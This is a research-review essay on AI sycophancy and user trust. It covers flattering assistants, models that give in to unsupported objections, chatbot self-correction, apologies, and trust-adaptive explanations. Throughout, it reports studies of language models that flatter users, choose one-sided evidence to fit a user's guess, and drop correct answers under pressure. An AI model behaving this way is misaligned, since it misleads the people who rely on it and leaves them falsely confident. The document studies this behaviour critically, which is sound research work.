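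But these experiments also differed in how obvious the agreement was, what researchers compared it with, and whether anyone saw the right answers. None randomly assigned people to factual or personal questions.

Users may also miss sycophancy in factual tasks if they don't know enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2026), Bo and colleagues studied novices who solved technical problems with an assistant's help. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions.

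Researchers would have to vary the proposed causes within one experiment to tell the explanations apart. They could ask the same people factual and personal questions, show only half of those people the correct answers to the factual questions, and include an assistant that neither flatters nor disapproves.

### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

Sycophancy can mislead a user even if she isn't vain. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that it can do so even when she updates her beliefs according to Bayes' rule.

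Suppose a café owner thinks it equally likely that customers stay away because of her prices or the parking. The real cause is parking. Whichever is the cause, 80% of customers' comments will mention it and 20% will mention the other. She tells an assistant that she suspects her prices and asks for a typical comment.

An independent assistant picks a real comment at random, which probably mentions parking. On average, this lowers her belief in the price theory from 50% to 32%. A sycophantic assistant instead produces a comment like those she would see if her theory were true. The comment has an 80% chance of mentioning prices, which raises her belief to 80%, and a 20% chance of mentioning parking, which lowers it to 20%. On average, her belief rises to 68%. After four comments about prices and one about parking, it would be about 98%.

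If she had happened to name parking first, the same assistant would have pushed her towards parking just as strongly. Batista and Griffiths prove that these movements cancel out across users. Let *b*(*h*) be a user's belief in hypothesis *h* at the start, and *m*(*e*) the chance that the assistant gives her the piece of evidence *e*. The assistant fits its evidence to whichever hypothesis she names. If users name each hypothesis *k* as often as they believe it, then

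$$m(e) = \sum_{k} b(k)\,P(e \mid k)$$

A user who applies Bayes' rule after seeing *e* divides by this same sum, so her belief in *h* becomes *b*(*h*)*P*(*e* | *h*)/*m*(*e*). Averaged over everything the assistant might produce, that is

$$\sum_{e} m(e)\cdot\frac{b(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{m(e)} = b(h)\sum_{e} P(e \mid h) = b(h)$$

The two *m*(*e*) terms cancel, and the probabilities of all possible evidence under *h* add up to 1, which leaves users' initial belief. As a group, users learn nothing about the world, but each one becomes more confident in the idea she happened to mention.

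The café owner's one mistake is assuming that the assistant chose its evidence without regard to what she had said. If she knew that it always fitted the comments to her theory, she should ignore them and stay at 50%. Finding out that an assistant is sycophantic is therefore a reason to give its agreement no weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite of what it says.

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with 557 people in a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. An assistant running on GPT-5.1 then gave them more sequences. If a participant suspected that the numbers rise by two, seeing 8-10-12 wouldn't reveal her mistake, because it fits both her rule and the true one. Seeing 2-8-14 would, because it fits only the true rule.

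| How the assistant behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave even-number sequences from a random list | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

The ordinary assistant also inflated people's confidence in their guesses about as much as the explicitly sycophantic behaviour did. The researchers had planned to compare the sequences that fitted people's guesses with those that contradicted them, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The largest gap was between the random list and the ordinary assistant, a comparison they had not planned. More people also dropped out with the random list, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating,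 compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the assistant confirmed.

Praise alone doesn't seem to have caused the harm, since people with the enthusiastic assistant found the rule at least as often as those with the ordinary one. The choice of examples may have mattered more. Someone who has learned to ignore an assistant's compliments could still accept one-sided evidence from it.

### How users notice sycophancy

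Outside experiments, users have to notice sycophancy themselves. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how users do this by searching a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

Many users recognized sycophancy by its wording, such as replies that opened by calling a question perfect or fantastic. Others tested the assistant. One start-up founder proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported all of them. Some users asked another model or a search engine the same question, and others reframed a question to see whether the answer changed.

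Users can check for sycophancy by asking the question again without revealing their view. This is close to how researchers identify sycophancy, and users don't need to know the right answer to do it. The check can mislead, because a language model may answer the same question differently for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. The wording of an answer is a less reliable sign, because it reveals flattery but not the understated agreement that people in Sun and Wang's experiment found authentic.

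Users who noticed sycophancy reacted in very different ways. Some told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or learned to ask neutral questions, such as what the benefits and drawbacks of bananas are rather than whether bananas had made them ill. One skipped the compliments and went straight to the content. Some moved to a competing assistant, and others kept ChatGPT for practical tasks but stopped confiding in it. One user, who had believed in a project because of ChatGPT's praise, lost all motivation and abandoned it after realising that the praise was flattery.

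In discussions found by searching for sycophancy, Noshin and colleagues estimated that only about 1.3% raised a problem with trust, while about 8% concerned custom instructions to reduce sycophancy. They used word lists, which miss some complaints and catch some irrelevant remarks. The figures measure what people wrote about, not how many users lose trust when they discover sycophancy, and they leave out users who never notice it, since those users wouldn't post about it.

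Not everyone objected, and positive sentiment was about as common as negative (10.0% and 9.5% of discussions). Some users said an affirming assistant had helped them through trauma, loneliness or a divorce. They may trust it to be kind without trusting it to be accurate, and evidence that it flatters them would not necessarily reduce that trust.

### After the flattery comes to light

The best-known public case of sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The company said the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable". As Sun and Wang recount, it acknowledged that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction had led to "overly supportive but disingenuous responses". Most of the experiments above ask people to rate an assistant minutes after it has agreed with them, so a developer who used one to choose a model could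 make the same mistake.

The problem existed before the update and continued after it was withdrawn. For their written disputes, Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update, and picked cases in which it sided with someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The complaints Noshin and colleagues collected date from after the withdrawal, and some are about GPT-5, a later model.

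None of these experiments follows the same users as they are flattered, find out, and later decide how much to rely on the assistant. Carro's comes closest, since half of her participants saw the right answers between questions and could then decide whether to keep using the assistant. But they answered only three questions in under half an hour. They could also blame an unfamiliar version of ChatGPT, an explanation unavailable to someone who finds that her everyday assistant has been flattering her for months. When Carro asked whether they would continue to use language models, most said yes, and 38% of those with the sycophantic assistant said they would do so under different conditions, such as with the standard version.

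Cheng and colleagues' live-chat study came close to testing whether trust won by flattery survives when users discover the flattery. At the end of the study, they told every participant that the researchers had decided in advance whether the assistant would agree or disagree. By then, participants had already rated how much they trusted the assistant and whether they would use it again. The researchers could have tested whether that trust survived by asking the same questions after the disclosure and again a few weeks later.

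## What the assistant says after an error or a challenge

How an assistant responds to its own mistake or a user's objection can change how much the user trusts the assistant. It may correct the mistake, apologise, promise to do better, defend its answer or back down. In everyday use, the response may also be the user's only clue to whether the assistant was wrong.

### Chatbots that correct themselves

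*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared three ways of correcting a chatbot's mistake, with 40 people randomly assigned to each. Participants chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used GPT-4o for small talk. Partway through, Drew repeated a common misconception about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and participants rated how much they believed it. After more small talk, they received a correction from a web page, from Drew itself or from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry. The table shows how far belief then fell and how participants rated Drew, all on seven-point scales.

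| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief were well within what chance could produce, so all three methods corrected the misconception about equally well. But participants rated Drew as significantly more trustworthy and expert when it corrected itself.

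Their comments suggest why. Some took the self-correction as a sign of honesty or thought Drew had made the original claim in good faith. Others concluded that Drew could learn. A correction from someone else shows that Drew was wrong but not that Drew has noticed, so the error still counts against Drew and the other party gets the credit. One participant in the expert group felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

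Drew may also have gained just by presenting the evidence. Participants rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59, about the same as Drew's when Drew gave the correction. Drew both admitted the mistake and explained the facts well, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of the two.

Participants rated Drew as more credible when it corrected itself than when the correction came from elsewhere, but they rated it only once, after the correction, so it may still have lost some trust. Every group received a correction, so the experiment can't show whether Drew would have kept more trust by saying nothing. The sample was also smaller than it appears, since the reported tests imply that the analysis covered 102 people.

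Participants who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more after the correction (r = 0.38), but only when it came from Drew. Sen and Lee therefore recommend that designers build rapport early, so that users take later corrections seriously. The same rapport could make a mistaken correction more persuasive. Their experiment couldn't test this because they scripted every correction to be right, while a real assistant has to find its own mistakes before it can correct them.

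### Apologies, promises and announced updates

Much of the research on trust repair concerns robots and other machines, so its results may not apply to language assistants. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) used a simulated image classifier. The 300 participants judged whether it had correctly named shapes or animals. They were not told the answers, but they could see errors such as an octopus being called a snake.

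The classifier was accurate at first, then made many mistakes, then became accurate again. Before the last phase, four groups each saw a different message from the classifier: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or an announcement of an update to its model. A fifth group saw no message. The classifier's accuracy was the same in every group, so any differences in trust came from the messages.

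Better performance alone restored only part of the trust lost through the mistakes. The announced update worked best, raising trust above its starting level. The apology was the next most effective, followed by the promise. Denial did worse than saying nothing.

An update gives users a reason to discount earlier mistakes, because those came from a version no longer in use. A promise gives them less reason to do so, and participants doubted that an AI could make one. The classifier in this experiment did improve after the announcement, but a company could announce an update that fixed nothing, and users who can't check the answers might take a long time to notice.

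After an error, an apology may do more to make a machine likeable than to make it seem competent. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people at one university worked with a four-legged robot that fetched building blocks and counted bricks. In the fetching task, average trust rose to 76.5 out of 100 after a success, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. After the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust recovered by 38%. After the apology in the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth returned to the high 70s, but its competence ratings reached only the low 60s. Every participant saw the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it.

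An error can reduce trust even when somebody catches it in time. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues studied a human adviser rather than a chatbot in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026). In their simulation, 157 people got help planning university courses. For some, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and then either the adviser or an AI system caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but those who had seen the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again.

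The AI system earned no extra trust for catching the mistake, but Dr. Kerry, who also corrected someone else's error, received high ratings. This may be because Dr. Kerry spoke to participants directly, whereas the AI system worked in the background and participants still dealt with the adviser.

### Repeated failures

People become less forgiving when failures repeat. In the robot study by Naderi and colleagues, 90% of participants were willing to give the robot another chance after one failure and 63% after two, although it apologised each time. Those who gave up on it often said that it had made two errors in two simple tasks. Their reaction is reasonable, since a second failure is further evidence about the robot's reliability even if the robot apologises.

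Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested a longer series of failures, also with robots. According to Innovation Toronto, 240 participants worked with a robot, and the researchers compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three failures, none of these fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst.

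In a University of Michigan press release, Robert said the result supported the adage "three strikes and you're out". That goes a little too far, because people may still trust the robot enough to keep using it even if their trust hasn't fully recovered. The university also reports Esterwood's point that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may never get the chance to do better, which is more useful for understanding language assistants. Trust could then recover even more slowly than in the betting game, where participants saw every later answer.

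Sen and Lee leave open whether self-correction still protects a chatbot's credibility after several mistakes. Users learn of another error with each correction, so a chatbot that often corrected itself could seem less reliable than one that made more mistakes and never mentioned them.

### What a concession tells the user

Drew volunteered its correction, but often the user objects first and the assistant has to decide whether to back down. If it backs down whenever someone objects, users can't tell from its admissions whether it was actually wrong.

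In an invented example, a user challenges 100 of an assistant's answers, 20 of which are wrong. The assistant then says it was wrong about 90% of the wrong answers (18) and 40% of the right ones (32). Only 18 of these 50 concessions concern real errors, so a concession raises the chance that an answer was wrong from 20% to 36%, which means the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong.

A second assistant concedes the same 18 wrong answers but only 5% of the right ones, or four. With this assistant, 18 of 22 concessions concern real errors, so a concession raises the chance of error to 82%. In general, if *e* is the share of challenged answers that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong answers conceded and *r* the share of right answers conceded, then

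$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{conceded}) = \frac{e\,w}{e\,w + (1-e)\,r}$$

When *w* and *r* are equal, the result is just *e*, and the user has learned nothing from the concession.

Unwarranted concessions can also distort the user's view of the assistant and of herself. If she takes every concession as proof of an error, she will count 50 errors instead of 20 among the first assistant's answers, and may start rejecting correct answers. She will also believe that half of her objections were right, when only a fifth were.

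Both assistants are more informative when they stand by an answer. The chance that the answer is wrong is then 2 in 50 for the first and 2 in 78 for the second. A user can get a rough idea of which kind of assistant she has by objecting to a few answers she knows are right.

### How often models abandon right answers

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an older experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. That figure includes both unwarranted concessions and proper corrections.

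Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured the two separately in small open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A simulated user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table covers the runs in which a model could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) before giving its final answer. The last column, calculated from Lee's figures, shows the minimum share of changed answers that had been wrong. The actual share is higher if the model sometimes swapped one wrong answer for another.

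| Model and questions | Wrong before the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Wrong, if the model changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 34% | 13.6% | 43.2% | at least 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 30% | 12.6% | 43.1% | at least 59% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 41% | 19.7% | 33.7% | at least 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 14% | 3.6% | 49.6% | at least 69% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 23% | 12.8% | 36.8% | at least 47% |

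A changed answer was therefore evidence of an error in every case, though far from proof. The models' wording was less informative. OLMo-2 opened at least 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but abandoned no more than 20% of its correct answers, so the opening line was a poor guide to whether it had changed its answer.

Whether it pays to challenge a model also depends on how accurate it is, because an accurate model has more right answers to lose. If *a* is its accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, a challenge changes accuracy by

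$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

This is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, that threshold is 76%. The model started at 66% and gained 5.7 points. For OLMo-2 on the science questions, the threshold is 74%. The model started at 77% and lost 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Models corrected far fewer mistakes when they had little room to reason. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong MMLU answers instead of 43%, and it still abandoned 8% of the right ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that bare challenges made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. Reply length may explain part of the disagreement, although the experiments could differ in other ways.

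#### Commercial models

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 short exchanges. Models sometimes change an answer even when nobody has objected, so the researchers compared each exchange with an otherwise identical one without the objection.

When a user fairly confidently stated the opposite answer to an arithmetic problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Most of the effect came from replies in which it visibly redid the calculation. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 17 points, and mostly without any visible calculation. On these problems, a concession from Haiku 4.5 was slight evidence that its first answer had been right.

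The wording of the objection also changed which models seemed easiest to sway, so no single percentage can describe how easily a model changes its answer. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict more often when the user stated the opposite view (38 points above the comparison) than when the user mildly questioned the answer (5 points). Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict more often after the mild challenge (22 points) than after the opposite view (13 points).

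Models can give in to pressure even when it adds no evidence. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that more aggressive challenges produced more agreement. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models gave up known answers more often when a user pressed a wrong opinion for several rounds than for one. But insults swayed the models Huang and Zhang tested less than civil challenges did.

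Telling a model not to give in to pressure has had mixed results. Instructions greatly changed accuracy under pressure in Naveed and Fain's tests, but in Lee's tests, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, at least when replies were short.

### Learning from a user or yielding to one

An assistant that never revised its answers would avoid unwarranted concessions, but it also couldn't accept valid corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that both kinds of revision come from the same process, which they call in-context updating, where a model revises its answers based on information in the conversation. On their account, sycophancy about facts occurs when the model gives a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

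Researchers tested four commercial models by adding a claim to factual questions and varying the source given for it. The models followed false claims from apparently credible sources, such as reference works, more often than the same claims from users. They also followed users somewhat more often than neutral third parties. When the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, users' false claims had about as much effect as before. This counts against the idea that models agree mainly to please the person reading the reply. Training on human approval could still have created the habit, which might persist even when the user won't see the answer.

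Models that were less likely to adopt a user's suggestion were also less likely to adopt one from a credible source. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were right answers to questions the model had first got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often the models gave in when they shouldn't have, but they do show that Opus 5 was much harder to correct. System prompts meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less likely to follow credible sources.

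Shapira and colleagues found a similar link inside two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers and set those weights to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from such sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and accepting credible corrections seem to depend on only some of the same weights.

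Some of Lee's results suggest that models can separate correcting wrong answers from abandoning right ones when they have enough room to reason. When replies were short, patterns inside the models that predicted which wrong answers they would correct also helped predict which right answers they would abandon. With full replies, those patterns added nothing to predictions based on the model's initial confidence.

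Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. By that standard, an assistant acts reasonably if it drops a right answer because a normally reliable textbook contradicts it, but not if it drops a wrong answer only because the user sounds annoyed.

A bare objection from someone who knows the subject can be good evidence of an error. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant gets 80% of questions about drug doses right. If a nurse objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, an answer she objects to has a 75% chance of being wrong, up from 20%. If someone else objects to half of all answers, right or wrong, the chance stays at 20%. Both may type the same words, and the assistant usually can't verify that one of them is a nurse. Shapira and colleagues don't settle how much weight the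 assistant should give to a user's claimed expertise or stated confidence.

When an assistant doesn't know how reliable the user is, it can treat an objection as a reason to check its answer, then base its reply on what it finds. Sonnet 4.6 did roughly this on the arithmetic problems. If the assistant also explains why it kept or changed its answer, the user can judge the reason instead of only seeing whether the answer changed.

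Written reasoning can make a model less likely to abandon a mistake. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a derivation with an error in one step and presented it as the model's own earlier reply. When challenged, the model gave up the wrong answer less often than when its earlier reply had stated only the wrong result. It still abandoned the flawed derivation in 57% or 38% of replies, depending on the challenge, compared with 6% or 4% for a sound derivation.

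## Experiments that adapt the assistant's help to the user's trust

An assistant can try to influence how a user treats its next answer before she objects to anything. If she has grown suspicious, it can give more reasons for the answer. If she accepts nearly everything, it can point out how the answer might be wrong, or make her wait before she decides. Srinivasan and Thomason tested all three methods in a series of experiments with laypeople and doctors.

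### How reliance varied with trust

Trust-adaptive help is only useful if a user's trust predicts the mistakes she is about to make. To check this, Srinivasan and Thomason first ran a study without it. Participants did 30 problems with a simulated AI, which gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 95%. After each problem, they rated their trust from 0 to 10. Laypeople with a university degree answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for a patient's symptoms. On their own, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. A calibrated version of the AI was right 71% of the time, and an overconfident version, which only laypeople used, was right 64% of the time.

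When doctors disagreed with the AI, how often they accepted its diagnosis varied considerably with their last trust rating. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Rejecting correct diagnoses was therefore the more common mistake, which is understandable because the doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI.

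Across the trust levels, the correlation between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are between averages for each level, so trust predicts any single decision much less well. They may also partly reflect participants who always give high ratings and accept most advice, rather than changes in anyone's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high or low trust as a cognitive bias that clouds judgement, which a correlation can't establish.

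Asking people to rate their trust doesn't seem to have changed how they behaved. A group that never gave ratings made about as many correct decisions as one that did (60.2% against 61.9%), and the two groups showed similar over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Arguments for and against the answer

In the main experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason randomly assigned laypeople to groups of 30 and doctors to groups of 20. One group got only the AI's answer and its confidence. Another also got an explanation with every answer, and a third got an explanation only when their trust had passed a threshold. People with trust below 5 saw a supporting explanation, which argued for the AI's answer. In a separate experiment, people with trust above 8 saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons to doubt the answer.

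For example, one science question was whether water dissolves salts so well because of its strong polarity or because of a low pH. The supporting explanation for polarity described how water molecules pull apart the charged particles in a salt. The counter-explanation still favoured polarity but added that a low pH could help with certain salts. Polarity is the right answer, so a trusting user who took the counter-explanation seriously might have switched to the wrong one.

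The researchers had GPT-4o write the explanations in advance and argue convincingly for every option, right or wrong, so a suspicious user could get a persuasive case for a wrong answer. The help still improved decisions in the moments it targeted. The ranges below cover the three combinations of task and AI, and "combined" is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

| | Supporting explanations, trust below 5 | Counter-explanations, trust above 8 |
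|---|---|---|
| Targeted mistake | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
| Combined inappropriate reliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

All the improvements from counter-explanations were statistically significant, and so were most of the improvements from supporting explanations. Supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident AI, which also produced the most low-trust moments.

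Explanations helped less when everyone always saw them, and sometimes did harm. With the calibrated AI, suspicious laypeople who always saw supporting explanations rejected even more right answers than those who saw none, and doctors who always saw them made less accurate decisions. When the AI was overconfident, trusting laypeople who always saw counter-explanations did worse than those who never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see a supporting explanation every time encounter so many misleading ones that they stop believing any, but didn't test this.

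In another experiment, each user in one group got whichever kind of explanation suited their current level of trust. With the calibrated AI, this group made more accurate decisions overall on both tasks than groups that got only one kind of explanation or none.

In all of these experiments, the AI showed the same confidence percentage for a given answer, such as 85%, however much the user trusted it. Only the accompanying text or waiting time changed. However, the counter-explanations expressed doubt in words such as "could potentially", so if stated confidence includes wording, trusting users got a less confident answer.

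### Pauses and a false message

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays without explanations, using the science questions and the calibrated AI. When trust was above 8, users saw the AI's answer but had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision. The delay reduced inappropriate reliance and made their decisions more accurate.

When trust was below 5, the delay came before the answer. For ten seconds, the screen displayed a message that the AI was thinking, although it did no extra reasoning. The researchers hoped that apparent effort would make suspicious users take the answer more seriously, but it brought no clear improvement. This doesn't show that users saw through the message, because a delay before an answer gives them nothing to think about except the question, which they have already answered once.

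Some of the benefit of supporting explanations may also have come from having more time to reconsider. Users who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so that they would read it. None of the experiments made suspicious users wait that long with only the answer in front of them.

### A real language model

A simulated AI has no reasoning of its own, so someone has to make up its explanations. In their last experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. The model worked through each science question ten times. Its most frequent answer became its recommendation, and the share of attempts that produced that answer became its stated confidence. Suspicious users saw the reasoning from an attempt that agreed with the recommendation, while trusting users saw the reasoning from one that disagreed.

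The table compares 30 people who got this help with 30 who didn't. It covers only disagreements at low or high trust, so it doesn't show how accurate people were over the whole session.

| | No help | Trust-adaptive help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The results resemble those with the simulated AI, although Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance test for them. The method also gives a trusting user no warning when all ten attempts reach the same wrong answer. The stated confidence is then 100% and there is no opposing argument to show, even though these are the errors she is most likely to believe.

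Users saw one piece of reasoning and couldn't reply to it, whereas a chat assistant can elaborate, compare alternatives and answer objections. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), in some research such exchanges have led to more appropriate reliance than fixed explanations, but they have also led people to over-rely on an AI that was wrong.

### Comparing moments of low trust

Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but it didn't keep their low-trust moments similar. An explanation can change a user's trust, which then determines whether the next problem counts as a low-trust moment.

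If each group contains ten suspicious people, five of whom are easy to win over, those five will soon rate their trust above 4 in the group with explanations. The remaining low-trust moments in that group then come from the five stubborn people, while in the group without explanations all ten stay suspicious. Comparing low-trust moments therefore compares stubborn people with a mix of stubborn and easily persuaded people, which makes the explanations look less effective than they were. The bias could also go the other way, for example if bad explanations lower the trust of people who readily accept advice, so that their responses are counted among the low-trust moments.

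Comparing all disagreements avoids this problem, because it doesn't select them by trust. Supporting explanations shown only at low trust also improved reliance and accuracy on this measure in every setting. Counter-explanations shown only at high trust did so in almost all cases, though the improvements were smaller than in the targeted moments. Srinivasan and Thomason didn't test these overall differences for significance, on the grounds that the AI behaved identically whenever trust wasn't extreme. A cleaner design would show the explanation with 50% probability each time a user's trust fell below 5, so that the moments with and without it otherwise differed only by chance.

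The percentages also come from few people, and some count more than others. A person can contribute anywhere from no low-trust moments to many, depending on how often they are suspicious. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried averaging over people, leaving out anyone with fewer than three relevant decisions. The trends were similar, but most groups had fewer than ten people left for measuring under-reliance or over-reliance at extreme levels of trust, so one unusual doctor could change a result noticeably.

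### When high trust is justified

A user who rates her trust in an assistant at 9 out of 10 may be trusting it the right amount. If the assistant is nearly always right and she often isn't, she should trust it, and regular counter-explanations could make her decisions worse.

This also affects how to read the combined measure. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the assistant is right, *U* the rate of under-reliance and *O* the rate of over-reliance. With two options per question, the share of disagreements that end in a wrong decision is

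$$\text{wrong decisions} = qU + (1-q)O$$

Adding *U* and *O* gives them equal weight, which is appropriate only when *q* is one half. That was roughly true for the science questions. If the AI is right 71% of the time, people are right 67% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the AI is right in about 55% of disagreements. If the AI were right 95% of the time, it would be right in about 90% of disagreements.

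In an invented example, a counter-explanation lowers over-reliance by 20 percentage points and raises under-reliance by 10, so the combined measure improves by 10 points. If the AI is right in 55% of 200 disagreements (110 right, 90 wrong), the counter-explanation prevents 18 wrong acceptances and causes 11 wrong rejections, which improves decisions overall. If the AI is right in 90% of them (180 right, 20 wrong), the same counter-explanation prevents only four wrong acceptances and causes 18 wrong rejections, which makes decisions worse overall.

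Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest comparing trust with what the AI can actually do. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had already built a system on that principle. They define over-trust by two conditions:

$$P_{\text{trust}} > \hat{P}_{\text{man}} \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}$$

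The first condition is that the user thinks the machine is more likely to succeed (*P*<sub>trust</sub>) than she is (*P̂*<sub>man</sub>). The second is that she is in fact more likely to succeed (*P*<sub>man</sub>) than the machine (*P*<sub>auto</sub>). The system infers the first condition from her choice to use the machine, without ever asking her about trust.

Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and checked the road for potholes, either by looking at a photograph themselves or by leaving the check to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time in a thunderstorm. The system warned participants who kept leaving the check to the drone during the storm. The warning was a red sign for one group, a falling tone for another, a drone with cartoon eyes for a third, and the message "This choice might not be a good idea." for a fourth.

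All participants could see the storm and an indicator of the drone's falling reliability. These had little effect on people who got no warning, who checked by eye 15% of the time in good weather and 22% in the storm. People who got the written warning checked 63% of the time in the storm. They were also significantly better at telling damaged roads from sound ones during the storm than people who got no warning. Their accuracy was 72%, compared with 60%, but the differences in accuracy between the five groups weren't statistically significant. The analysis covers 116 of the 194 participants, because the others flew the drone off course and ran out of time.

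Okamura and Yamada didn't tell participants whether each inspection was correct, so their warning worked without the immediate feedback that Srinivasan and Thomason's participants received. But they controlled the weather in the experiment and knew that people did better than the drone in a storm. To use the written warning in a chat, an assistant would have to identify the questions that its user can judge better than it can. It might reasonably treat her as the better judge of her own symptoms or her employer's habits, but for most factual questions it would need some information about what she knows.

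### Estimating trust from an interaction

Srinivasan and Thomason's participants rated their trust after every problem, which few people would do in everyday use. An assistant would usually have to estimate trust from the conversation. Two attempts to do something similar used very different information.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried to predict how much people in their betting game would stake on each question, up to 10 cents. Always guessing the same amount gave an average error of 3.2 cents. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reduced the error to 2.9 cents when given only the AI's stated confidence, and to 2.0 cents when also given a summary of the user's history. A recurrent neural network, which processes the interactions in order, reduced it to 1.8 cents.

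Most of the gain from including the user's history probably reflects personal habits. The user's average bet so far was the most useful piece of information, and in one of the models it was about twice as important as the AI's confidence. Someone who has been betting 8 cents will probably bet about 8 cents again, whether because she trusts the AI, trusts her own judgement or likes to gamble.

History was much less useful for predicting whether people would accept an answer. The random forest predicted this correctly 81.8% of the time from stated confidence alone and 82.8% with history added. The recurrent network reached 85.0%. Stated confidence was almost the only clue participants had in that game, so it largely determined their decisions.

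Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the outcomes of earlier problems, without using the ratings. One of their methods keeps a running score τ between −1 and 1, which starts at 0 and changes after each answer:

$$\tau_t = r\,(2a_t - 1) + (1 - r)\,\tau_{t-1}$$

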